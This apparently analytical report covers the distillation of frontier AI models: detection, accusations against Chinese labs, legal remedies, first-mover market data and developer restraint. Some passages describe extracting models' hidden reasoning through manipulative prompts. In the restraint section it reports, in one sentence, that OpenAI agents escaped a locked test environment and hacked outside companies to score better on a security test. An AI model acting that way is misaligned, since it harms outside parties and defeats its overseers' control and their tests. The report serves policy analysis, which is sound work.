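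Detectors are likely to flag some honest customers by mistake because most customers aren't distilling anything. As an invented example, suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, 10,000 of which belong to distillation campaigns. A detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would flag 9,000 distilling accounts and about 10,000 honest ones. Looking for links between accounts should reduce the errors, since unrelated customers rarely share a payment card and send nearly identical prompts at the same moment.

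Linking the accounts in a distillation campaign requires the provider to keep and compare information about who its customers are and what they ask. Anthropic says it used such data to trace some accounts to individual researchers at a rival laboratory, which shows how much the data can reveal about any customer. Anthropic also shares technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud companies and authorities. Sharing helps to catch a campaign that moves between providers, but if one company wrongly flags a customer, that customer could lose access to several models.

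Defences against distillation are especially likely to hinder independent testers. Benchmarks, like distillation, involve many similar questions about one skill, so a test run can look like distillation. Anthropic has tightened its checks on education, security-research and startup accounts because fraudsters often used them, but outside researchers are likely to need these accounts too.

### Refusals and restricted access

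Refusing to answer in one field protects that field without degrading the rest of the model. Anthropic's safeguards stop Claude Fable 5 from answering certain cybersecurity questions, and Anthropic reports that these safeguards defeated a rival's attempt to learn cyber skills from the model. Javaheri and colleagues consider this a sensible trade-off for dangerous skills. Refusing would make no sense for ordinary programming, which many customers pay for and followers most want to copy.

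Even narrow refusals affect other work. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warned that its cyber safeguards might flag legitimate activity and slow or stop tasks, including some unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A ChatGPT user can review a flagged action, but a flagged API task stops.

Providers can also restrict who gets access. Anthropic does not sell Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, and OpenAI now requires approval for services that resell direct access to its models. The most restrictive option is to offer a model only to selected customers, which some developers have done for safety reasons. A rival can't train on answers it never receives, so this is in principle the strongest defence against distillation.

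Turning away customers can also be the most expensive defence. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was about $4.5 billion, so losing customers who provided 1% of it would have cost about $45 million. That is more than four times the highest earlier estimate of what MiniMax's and Moonshot's copied tokens would have cost at list price. The loss might still be worthwhile if it delayed a strong competitor, but nobody has measured how long the delay would be.

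Restricted release also means fewer people can check the developer's claims. Outside researchers can't compare the model with its rivals or look for faults unless the developer gives them access, and a developer may prefer testers who are unlikely to embarrass it.

Blocking distillation also leaves followers other ways to catch up. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general release, but Zhipu's GLM-5.3 soon came close to matching it at building complete attacks.

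## Accusations, terms of service and the law

By December 2026, American AI companies and government agencies had accused eight Chinese firms of covertly training on American models. The accusers have published far more about how much these firms took than about how much it helped them. No court appears to have ruled on any of the claims.

### The accusations in order

In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek, but gave no details. In February 2026 it sent Congress a memo accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories' work, according to Computer Weekly. OpenAI also told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models, Just Security reports. Google describes a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model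 as intellectual property theft, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

On 23 February Anthropic published much larger numbers, saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek's share was the smallest, but Anthropic said the company had used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning and to write replies to political questions that would satisfy Chinese censors. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

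ASIS International quotes an April White House memo in which Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, alleged that coordinated campaigns were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts. In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million Claude responses, according to *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026). In July, six days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Kratsios said the company had built a sophisticated platform to copy Claude Fable 5.

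On 8 September the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu). The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' AI development, "not merely a supplement" to it, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of what the companies were doing.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from the same month, accuses seven companies. It adds Xiaomi and SenseTime to the agencies' list but leaves out StepFun. These are the minimum numbers of exchanges in Anthropic's two reports:

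| Company | February report | September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count | – |
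| SenseTime | – | no count | – |

The totals cover different periods, so they are a poor guide to which company was most active at any one time. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day during its two weeks, over three times Moonshot's average of 250,000.

Some of the alleged methods go well beyond asking questions through fake accounts. Anthropic says that MiniMax used a shell company to resell access to Claude and OpenAI's models, apparently to collect customers' conversations, and that SenseTime bought such conversations from data vendors. It also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and passed off the answers as their own, and that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period.

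If that is true, some people who formed opinions of Kimi through Moonshot's own service were judging Claude without knowing it. Tests like CAISI's would not be affected, because they run on downloaded weights.

At the end of September, OpenAI also reported a campaign targeting its models' hidden reasoning and linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) notes that the company offered no hard evidence for that link.

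American firms have also accused each other of breaking terms of service. In August 2025 *Wired* reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Anthropic said OpenAI's engineers had broken its terms by using its coding tools before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that testing competitors' models was industry standard. The dispute shows how broadly a provider can interpret its own terms. Anthropic did not, however, allege anything like the networks of false identities in the Chinese cases.

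### The replies

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not answered Anthropic's February accusation when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. DeepSeek had denied an earlier version of the charge in 2025, when it told the reviewers of its *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. That denial does not cover the later campaigns that Anthropic alleged.

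China's commerce ministry called the agencies' allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington used them to suppress Chinese firms. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) also reports the ministry's argument that distillation is a neutral technique and that many American companies have used it on Chinese models. The article, published in the Chinese state-owned *Global Times*, says the advisory provided no evidence.

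The ministry is right that American firms distill Chinese models, as Nvidia does with DeepSeek's. This is technically like distilling American models, but DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that expressly allows distillation, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it for their models.

Chinese officials were a little more accommodating in private. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, American officials warned that collecting model output could in some cases amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese side said it was open to acting against theft but made no concrete commitments, according to a US official quoted in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

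The same official said Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters distillation was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

### What Reuters found in 300 documents

Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. The documents are useful evidence because they don't depend on the American companies' logs. In a November 2024 paper, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with another OpenAI model, and training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples. In April 2025 Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material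 in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models.

Government documents encourage distillation as a way to spread AI through Chinese industry, but don't instruct companies to distill American models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation attracted teams short of computing power because they could pay for a difficult answer once and use it many times.

The documents show that Chinese developers distill American models routinely and often openly. They contain much less information about covert campaigns or about how much of a leading Chinese model's ability came from American models' answers. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

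### How far the evidence goes

The companies making the accusations hold the logs, and they also want policy changes from the government. Anthropic has long supported limits on chip exports to China. When it published its February accusation, it argued that if Chinese laboratories made their rapid progress by copying, that progress is not evidence that the limits have failed. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic cited distillation again in July when it called for tighter controls. *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (新智元, 2026) reports that OpenAI's November statement also called for legislation and stronger export controls.

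The critics can have interests too. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), the expert who dismisses the charge against Alibaba is Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at SenseTime, a company that Anthropic accused three months later.

The claim that Chinese firms used American models covertly and on a large scale is still fairly convincing. Several companies reported similar behaviour, and Anthropic described how it identified the firms. For example, account data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and the timing of MiniMax's requests matched its published product plans. But outsiders can't check the data, and a shared proxy network makes it easier to attribute requests to the wrong firm. Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used were also carrying requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

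The evidence that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development is much weaker. An exchange with Claude is not necessarily a training example. Zhipu used most of its 3.4 million exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected, and Moonshot's total includes answers it passed on to customers. Alibaba also used Claude to help design its models and build training environments. That may have been valuable, but it is closer to using a coding assistant than to distillation.

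Even the number of examples actually used for training would not show how much a model gained, since s1 improved greatly in mathematics with only 1,000 examples. To measure the gain, someone would have to train the same Chinese model with and without the American data. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant improvements with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but it did not include the figures in its report.

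Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said the government was finding watermarks from American models in many Chinese ones. Even a reliable watermark would not show whether the developer had extracted the watermarked text itself, bought it from a reseller or picked it up from the web, or how much that text improved its model.

ByteDance is a possible counterexample to the agencies' broad claim about the Chinese industry. Its founder reportedly barred researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). Neither Anthropic nor the agencies have accused the company. But ByteDance is far richer than Moonshot or Zhipu, so its progress doesn't show that they could have managed without distillation.

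### Dates that don't fit

The agencies say DeepSeek used 12 American models to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. At least eight came out after the original R1, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and all the Claude and Gemini models on the list. DeepSeek updated both R1 and V3 later, so the agencies may have meant the whole R1 and V3 families. But that doesn't explain why the list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in late September 2025, well after the period the agencies give.

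These errors make the advisory a poor source on what went into R1, but they don't clear DeepSeek, since GPT-4 and GPT-4o could still have contributed to the original versions. The list for Moonshot is also odd, because it includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that Moonshot could use without an account.

The agencies also say Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. K3 came out 37 days after Fable 5's release on 9 June 2026, so Moonshot had little time to collect the data, train on it and test the result. Moonshot posted K3's weights 11 days later, which gave it 48 days in total if it changed the model again before posting them.

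That is too little time to pre-train a model of K3's size, but enough to fine-tune one. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples to distill R1, and at 250,000 exchanges a day, Moonshot could have gathered that many in just over three days. Moonshot could therefore have used Fable 5 to improve the last stage of K3's training, but it must have built most of the model before Fable 5 was publicly available.

Anthropic's report also doesn't quite match the agencies' claim. It says the campaigns targeted Anthropic's Opus models and that only one distillation case involved a model of Fable's or Mythos's class. It discusses Fable in connection with Zhipu, which gave up trying to learn cyber skills from it. The agencies may have other evidence, but they haven't published it.

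Fable's hidden reasoning was also harder to extract. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* reports that in July researchers could recover the reasoning of other Claude models by passing it to a weaker one, but this did not work for Fable 5. An August 2026 comparison of writing style, in an appendix, was suggestive but inconclusive.

### What the terms forbid

OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions. Anthropic's terms bar customers from training competing systems without permission, and the company doesn't sell Claude in China. A Chinese laboratory that opened Claude accounts under false names to collect training data would therefore break at least two of Anthropic's rules.

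These rules are contracts, which normally bind only those who agreed to them. A laboratory that buys conversations from a reseller may never have accepted the provider's terms. If the laboratory used fake accounts, the provider must first prove who was behind them. It must then prove its losses, which could range from unpaid usage fees to business lost to a better competitor. Even if the provider wins in an American court, it may struggle to collect from a company whose assets are in China.

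Providers can enforce their terms much more easily by closing accounts than by going to court. This stops further collection, but the laboratory keeps the data it already has.

### Copyright, trade secrets and computer misuse

Copyright is probably the weakest basis for a claim. American copyright law requires a human author, and a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025 that it does not protect a work created entirely by a machine. OpenAI and Anthropic also assign whatever rights they have in an answer to the customer who asked for it. A copied model might reproduce copyrighted text written by humans, but the rights to that text would usually belong to someone other than the AI company.

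Trade-secret law is more promising for hidden reasoning than for ordinary answers. A company must have tried to keep the information secret, and the other side must have obtained it by improper means, such as misrepresentation. Providers hide reasoning traces and block attempts to extract them, but they sell the answers to millions of people. American law also allows reverse engineering, so a court would have to decide whether using deceptive prompts to extract a model's reasoning is lawful reverse engineering or theft. 虎嗅网's *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, notes that the provider would also have to connect the answers taken from its model to the rival's abilities, which query counts can't do.

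The main computer-misuse law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids access without authorisation. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that people entitled to information in a computer do not break the law merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. This makes it hard to treat every breach of a chatbot's terms as hacking. The law applies more readily to the use of stolen passwords and API keys, which Anthropic says some of the proxy networks used. OpenAI's September case is less clear, because OpenAI says the operators manipulated its models into reproducing protected reasoning without breaking its encryption or getting into its databases.

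虎嗅网 points out that prosecutors would also have trouble reaching suspects overseas. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (2026), Ryan Fedasiuk is more optimistic about the tools Washington already has. He proposes sanctions for industrial-scale fraud rather than for distillation itself. He argues that a general ban would be unenforceable, because any customer can turn a model's answers into training data, and that it would protect two or three leading laboratories at everyone else's expense. He also thinks stopping the campaigns would slow Chinese progress but not stop it.

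Fedasiuk's line is easier to defend than a ban because using false identities and stolen cards is wrong whatever the data are for. But it would not cover a laboratory that paid an apparently legitimate reseller for the same conversations.

### The charge of double standards

Many people found it hard to sympathise with Anthropic, which had agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it downloaded books from pirate libraries to train its models. The settlement came to about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes a Reddit user who responded "How the turn tables" to the February accusation.

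Owners of the rights to 274 songs recorded by Elvis Presley are suing Anthropic for nearly $50 million, according to Law360's *Anthropic Pilfered Elvis Presley Songs To Train AI, Suit Says*. Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books* describes similar claims against the companies behind Grok.

This criticism doesn't show that the accusations are false, and a company can be both a victim and an offender. But it weakens any argument that training on someone else's work without permission is theft in itself. In the case Anthropic later settled, a judge ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated ones was not. If other courts agree, a distiller could also claim fair use, and the strongest complaint would again be about how it got the text.

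The campaigns may also have harmed people outside the AI industry. Anthropic says the conversations that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi sent to Claude included names, email addresses and company data. It thinks sending them probably broke privacy laws and the three companies' own terms. Customers whose data was sent might have a simpler complaint than Anthropic does, because they would not have to prove that any model improved.

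### Lawsuits, bills and sanctions

Anthropic had not announced a lawsuit when Lichtenberg wrote in February, and by early December there was still no sign that anyone had sued a Chinese laboratory over distillation. Bessent threatened sanctions in July, but the government had not put any company on the Entity List over distillation by mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). American suppliers need a licence to export to firms on that list. Zhipu has been on it since January 2025 for other reasons and still built GLM-5.3, so listing the others might not slow them much.

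Congress has several proposals before it:

| Proposal | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Use export controls and sanctions against foreign firms that extract American models | Passed by the House, according to 虎嗅网 in July; not yet law in mid-November |
| China FIREWALL Act | Ban federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software built on them | Introduced on 1 October |
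| AI Cyber Defense Act | Have the standards agency NIST write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation attacks | Announced on 22 October |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | Ban the Pentagon from using models from ten Chinese developers, and models derived from them | Not yet law in mid-October |

Supporters of the first bill argue that it would give the United States more time to develop its models safely before China catches up (Hansen, 2026, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*). Whether it would depends on how much distillation contributes to China's progress, which nobody has measured.

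The AI Cyber Defense Act is the least punitive proposal, but it would require NIST to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that helps open models improve. Pat Harrigan, one of its sponsors, told Johnson that China could stay six to 12 months behind for 5% to 10% of the cost, then speed up if American investment falters (*Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026).

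The definition matters for the Senate provision, which covers models substantially derived from Chinese ones through distillation. Under it, the Pentagon might have to decide whether it can still use Nvidia's Nemotron.

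## Market evidence on whether being first pays

OpenAI brought the chatbot to a mass audience and released the first reasoning model. It still has the most users of any AI company, but one survey found that its share of business use halved between the end of 2023 and mid-2025. Whether OpenAI benefited from being first therefore depends on the measure used, a problem marketing researchers encountered long before chatbots.

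### Pioneers in older markets

Montgomery and Lieberman (1988), in *First Movers Advantages*, reviewed the research and found three ways being first can help. A pioneer may keep a technical lead, take scarce assets before its rivals can, or win customers who would find it costly to switch. Followers have other advantages, since they can build on work the pioneer paid for and wait until it is clear what customers want. New technology can also help them enter the market, especially if the pioneer is slow to adapt. Montgomery and Lieberman later added network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it, to the pioneer's possible advantages.

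Technical leads in frontier AI last only months, and a chatbot does not become much more useful when more people use it. A leader therefore has to rely mainly on switching costs and on scarce assets such as chips and capital to keep its advantage.

Studies from the 1980s seemed to show that pioneers had average market shares of about 30%. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, suspected that this figure was too high because the main database included only surviving businesses and let them report whether they were pioneers, which 52% said they were. They instead used old articles and books to trace about 500 brands in 50 product categories. In the 36 categories where they could identify the first firm to sell the product, 47% of pioneers had failed and only 11% still led the market.

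Pioneers had an average market share of 10%. Those that survived averaged 19%, so leaving out the failures explains about half of the gap between 10% and the earlier 30%. Firms that led during a market's early growth did much better. Only 8% failed and 53% still led, although they had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer. Golder and Tellis credit these firms' willingness to spend heavily on building the market.

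The results depend partly on how researchers define a market. Golder and Tellis count Xerox as a follower in copying machines, while Lieberman and Montgomery's *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012) treats it as the pioneer of plain-paper copying. Golder and Tellis have a good reason to prefer broad categories, since almost any successful firm is first in a market defined narrowly enough.

Market share is also a poor substitute for profit. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip* describes a 1997 analysis that found studies using market share were far more likely to favour pioneers. A 2003 study found that pioneers earned higher profits for 12 to 14 years and lower profits afterwards.

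Language models look like a hard market for pioneers. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* found that pioneers do worse where customers care most about quality and where later entrants can use much better technology. But Samsung offers at least one encouraging precedent. According to Lieberman and Montgomery, it was first with several generations of memory chips, earned high profits on each before competition pushed prices down, and invested those profits in the next.

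### ChatGPT and Gemini

ChatGPT, launched in November 2022, kept growing after rivals matched GPT-4 in early 2024. It had 100 million weekly users in 2023, more than 800 million in October 2025 and 1.2 billion in September 2026.

Google started later but could promote its Gemini app to people who already used its other products. Alphabet, Google's parent company, said in October 2026 that the app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year before. Monthly counts include people who use an app too rarely to appear in most weekly counts, so Gemini is further behind OpenAI than a comparison of its monthly total with OpenAI's weekly total would show. Google's existing products helped it win a huge audience without visibly shrinking OpenAI's, and both audiences grew by about half in a year.

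ChatGPT's large audience is the best evidence for a lasting benefit from being first, though OpenAI also kept improving its models. That audience doesn't guarantee a profit, since only a small minority of users pay.

### Business customers

Several of the surveys of business customers come from investors in the companies they rank, so they need careful reading. Menlo Ventures (2025), which backs Anthropic and OpenRouter, surveyed 150 technical decision-makers at start-ups and large firms. An earlier Menlo report, quoted by Willison (2024), gives the figures for 2023 and 2024. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports a survey of executives at 100 large companies for Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI. SaaStr's *Who’s Winning Enterprise AI Now* reports an Enterprise Technology Research survey of about 500 respondents.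 Ramp, which sells company payment cards, counts how many of its customers pay each AI provider. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) gives its latest data.

| Source | Date | What it measures | OpenAI (%) | Anthropic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures | End of 2023 | Share of business use | 50 | 12 |
| Menlo Ventures | November 2024 | Share of business use | 34 | 24 |
| Menlo Ventures | July 2025 | Share of business use | 25 | 32 |
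| Wang and colleagues | January 2026 | Firms using it in production | 78 | 44 |
| SaaStr | March 2026 | Firms using it and planning to continue | 56 | 48 |
| Ramp | October 2026 | Firms paying for it that month | 40.6 | 44.8 |

In each investor's survey, the company it had invested in came first. Differences in method could explain this, because Menlo included start-ups and measured how much firms used each model, while Andreessen Horowitz surveyed only large firms. Wang and colleagues also estimate that OpenAI received about 56% of large companies' spending on models. Both surveys found that Anthropic was catching up quickly, which is harder to attribute to the choice of sample.

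### Reasoning models, coding agents and video

OpenAI's lead in reasoning does not seem to have won it much business. Between November 2024 and July 2025, as rivals caught up with o1, OpenAI's share in Menlo's surveys fell by nine percentage points. DeepSeek had only 1%, despite R1. Anthropic gained the most, although it released its first reasoning model after OpenAI and DeepSeek. OpenAI might have lost more without o1, and Menlo's measure leaves out ChatGPT subscriptions. Some of the benefit of reasoning models went to the whole industry. In a survey by Wang and colleagues, 54% of executives said these models had sped up their companies' adoption of AI.

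Coding agents are the strongest commercial case for being first. Anthropic put Claude Code on general release in May 2025. The company's revenue rose 14-fold, from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*). Open-weight models caught up with Claude Opus 4.5 only near the end of that period. GPT-5.2 had scored higher than Opus on SemiAnalysis's tests, but Cloutier and colleagues consider OpenAI's coding software at the time crude by comparison. Anthropic's advantage was in the whole product, which tests of the model alone did not measure.

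Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that growth then slowed in the third quarter of 2026, but expects it to pick up again. Better rivals may have contributed to the slowdown. But Kharazian found that AI spending by all Ramp customers rose only 1.65% in October, so demand may simply have cooled.

In Golder and Tellis's terms, Anthropic was an early leader in coding tools rather than a pioneer. Microsoft's GitHub Copilot faced little competition before Claude became popular, and the startup Cognition showed its Devin agent in March 2024. Claude already had 42% of business use for writing code, against OpenAI's 21%, in a survey that Menlo ran only weeks after Claude Code's general release.

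Fast-growing revenue also doesn't prove that the lead has paid for itself. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, or $8.3 billion excluding a non-cash accounting charge of $72.4 billion. Mowshowitz nevertheless considers the company profitable, citing positive cash flow of $3.9 billion.

OpenAI gained little from being first to show high-quality AI video. By the time it released Sora, three rivals already had customers. A demonstration cannot make it harder for customers to switch, because nobody has yet built anything on the product. OpenAI has since decided to close Sora, but this does not prove that video was a bad business for whoever sold it first, because OpenAI had other uses for its chips and staff.

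### How many customers stay

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter. Its authors work for OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz. They grouped each model's users by starting month and counted how many were active in later months. Most groups shrank quickly. The groups that kept the largest share of their users, which started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, still had about 40% in the fifth month.

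Aubakirova and colleagues argue that these users stayed because the model was the first to solve a problem they had. They had built their software around it, so switching to a slightly better rival was not worth the trouble. Users who arrived later, when several models could do the same job, had less reason to stay. Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.0 Flash never had a loyal first group of users.

The pattern is suggestive, but the researchers identified the loyal groups afterwards and could not read users' requests to see what problems they had solved. Gemini 2.5 Pro also fits the pattern less well, because it had lost the top place on Epoch AI's index two months before its most loyal users arrived. It may still have been the best model for their work.

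Even 40% is low by the standards of other software. Tunguz (2026) assumes in *The AI Colander* that software companies keep about 90% of their customers over five months, and puts Facebook and Instagram at about 80%. But this comparison understates how well AI companies keep customers, because a customer who leaves one model may move to a newer one from the same company. In Menlo's 2025 survey, 66% of respondents had upgraded models with their existing provider over the past year, 23% had not changed models and only 11% had switched provider. Within a month of Claude 4's release, 45% of Anthropic's users had moved to Claude 4 Sonnet.

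Many firms use models from more than one developer. Wang and colleagues found that 81% of large companies were using or testing three or more model families, a share that had risen from 68% in less than a year. In Ramp's October data, 56.8% of customers paid for any AI, and the shares paying Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 85.4%. At least 28.6% must therefore have paid both, which is half of the firms that paid for AI.

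A firm that already pays two providers can move work between them without signing a new contract, so a low rate of switching may hide large changes in spending. Ramp's adoption figures would not show these changes either, because they count any payment during the month, whether it is for a single subscription or a million-dollar bill (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). This matters because 1% of Ramp's customers account for 80% of what its customers spend on OpenAI and Anthropic.

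### What goes to cheaper followers

Open-weight models handled about a third of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025. In Menlo's July 2025 survey, they accounted for only 13% of business use, down from 19% six months earlier. OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to try new models, so the 13% figure is probably closer to large companies' usage at the time. Followers have improved since, and by August 2026 Fireworks, which hosts open-weight models, was processing 40 trillion tokens a day. That was twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March, according to Cloutier and colleagues.

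Followers that charge less than the leader have a smaller share of revenue than of tokens. If they handle a third of all tokens at a fifth of the leader's price, they collect 9% of the revenue. In October 2026, the top models from OpenAI and Anthropic still accounted for 69.5% of Ramp customers' spending on models, slightly more than in September.

Aubakirova and colleagues conclude that customers care little about price, because a model that costs 10% less has only 0.5% to 0.7% more usage. This comparison is weak evidence, since expensive models are usually better and their quality attracts customers whom the price might otherwise put off. A proper test would be to cut one model's price and change nothing else.

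Followers can also hurt a leader by forcing it to charge less, even if it keeps its customers. Kharazian found that the average price per million tokens fell by 21% in one month, and expects SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, to add to the pressure on prices. The share of Ramp's customers that paid SpaceXAI rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in October.

### Two readings of a short lead

On one reading, a lead of a few months is worth little, because customers try each new model, rivals match it, and prices fall before the leader has recovered its costs. The reasoning and video cases fit this reading well. On another reading, a short lead can be profitable for years if it comes when a model first becomes good enough for some valuable kind of work. The leader then wins customers and data, and investors give it the money to stay ahead, much as Samsung's early profits paid for its next chips. ChatGPT and Claude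 Code fit this second reading better. Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it, according to Mowshowitz.

The second reading is more convincing for the two products that created large new markets, but the right moment is easy to identify after the money has arrived. This reading also risks crediting a firm's lead for what its other strengths achieved. Anthropic's investors may have been paying for its researchers and plans, which it would have had without a lead. The evidence on data is even weaker, since none of these surveys measures whether customers' use of a model improves the next one.

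Retention after five months cannot settle the matter. Suppose that a lead brings in 2,400 extra customers and 40% remain after five months, or 960. If 60% of the remaining customers leave in every later five-month period, only about 154 will be left after 15 months, and the lead was worth little. If those who stayed for five months have settled in, nearly all 960 will still be paying. (The customer numbers are invented.)

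OpenAI and Anthropic could use their billing records to test whether being first pays. They could compare customers who joined during a lead with similar customers who joined after a rival had caught up, and follow their total spending, including upgrades, for two years. If the first group stays longer and pays more for the same work, the lead had lasting value. If the groups soon look alike, the lead mostly brought sales forward.

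Outsiders would learn most from the leader's profit margins in the year after a rival matches its product. Stable margins would mean customers were paying for something the rival could not copy. If revenue held steady while margins fell, the leader would have kept its customers only by giving up most of its profit. Anthropic's accounts for the year after the release of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 should provide the first good test, although the company will have released several new models by then.

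## Fast followers and the case for restraint

A leader that worries about the dangers of its own models can hold back in three ways. It can develop new models more slowly, finish a model but delay its release, or release the model and publish less about how it works. Rivals that catch up in months make all three more expensive, because customers can soon go elsewhere. But holding back also takes something away from the rivals:

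| What the leader does | What followers lose | What followers keep |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes less | New methods to read | Distillation, hiring, knowing that the result is possible |
| Announces a model but delays its release | The chance to distill that model | Hiring, knowing that the result is possible, any published methods |
| Builds a model in secret | Distillation and most of the demonstration effect | Hiring |
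| Slows its development | Future models to learn from | Every route to the leader's existing models |

Followers can do their own research in every case.

These choices also guard against different dangers. Delaying a release keeps a risky model away from criminals, but the developer still runs it. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to score better on a security test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A delayed release would not have prevented that. Publishing less keeps methods from careless rivals but makes a developer's work harder for outsiders to check. Leading developers often withhold methods, probably because this also protects their business, as it did with GPT-4 and o1.

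### Two models that developers held back

A common objection to restraint is that it achieves nothing because someone else will soon have the same model. Cloutier and colleagues write that "nothing stays secret forever" and that the only question is how long a secret takes to get out.

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. It published a paper but released only a version with 124 million parameters, because it feared that people would use the full model to write fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model on 5 November, almost nine months after the announcement.

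By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. On 22 August two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, put their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy online and estimated that it would cost about $50,000 to make. But Hugging Face, and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, followed OpenAI's example and adopted staged releases.

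OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay can't explain much of this, since a full-size copy had been online for almost 11 weeks. GPT-2 was probably less dangerous than OpenAI had feared.

The danger was much clearer with Claude Mythos Preview. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic released the model only to selected partners, saying that the software industry needed time to prepare for its hacking skills. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (AWS, 2026) says that companies and open-source maintainers whose software affects hundreds of millions of people had priority for access. Anthropic later gave access to about 150 more organisations.

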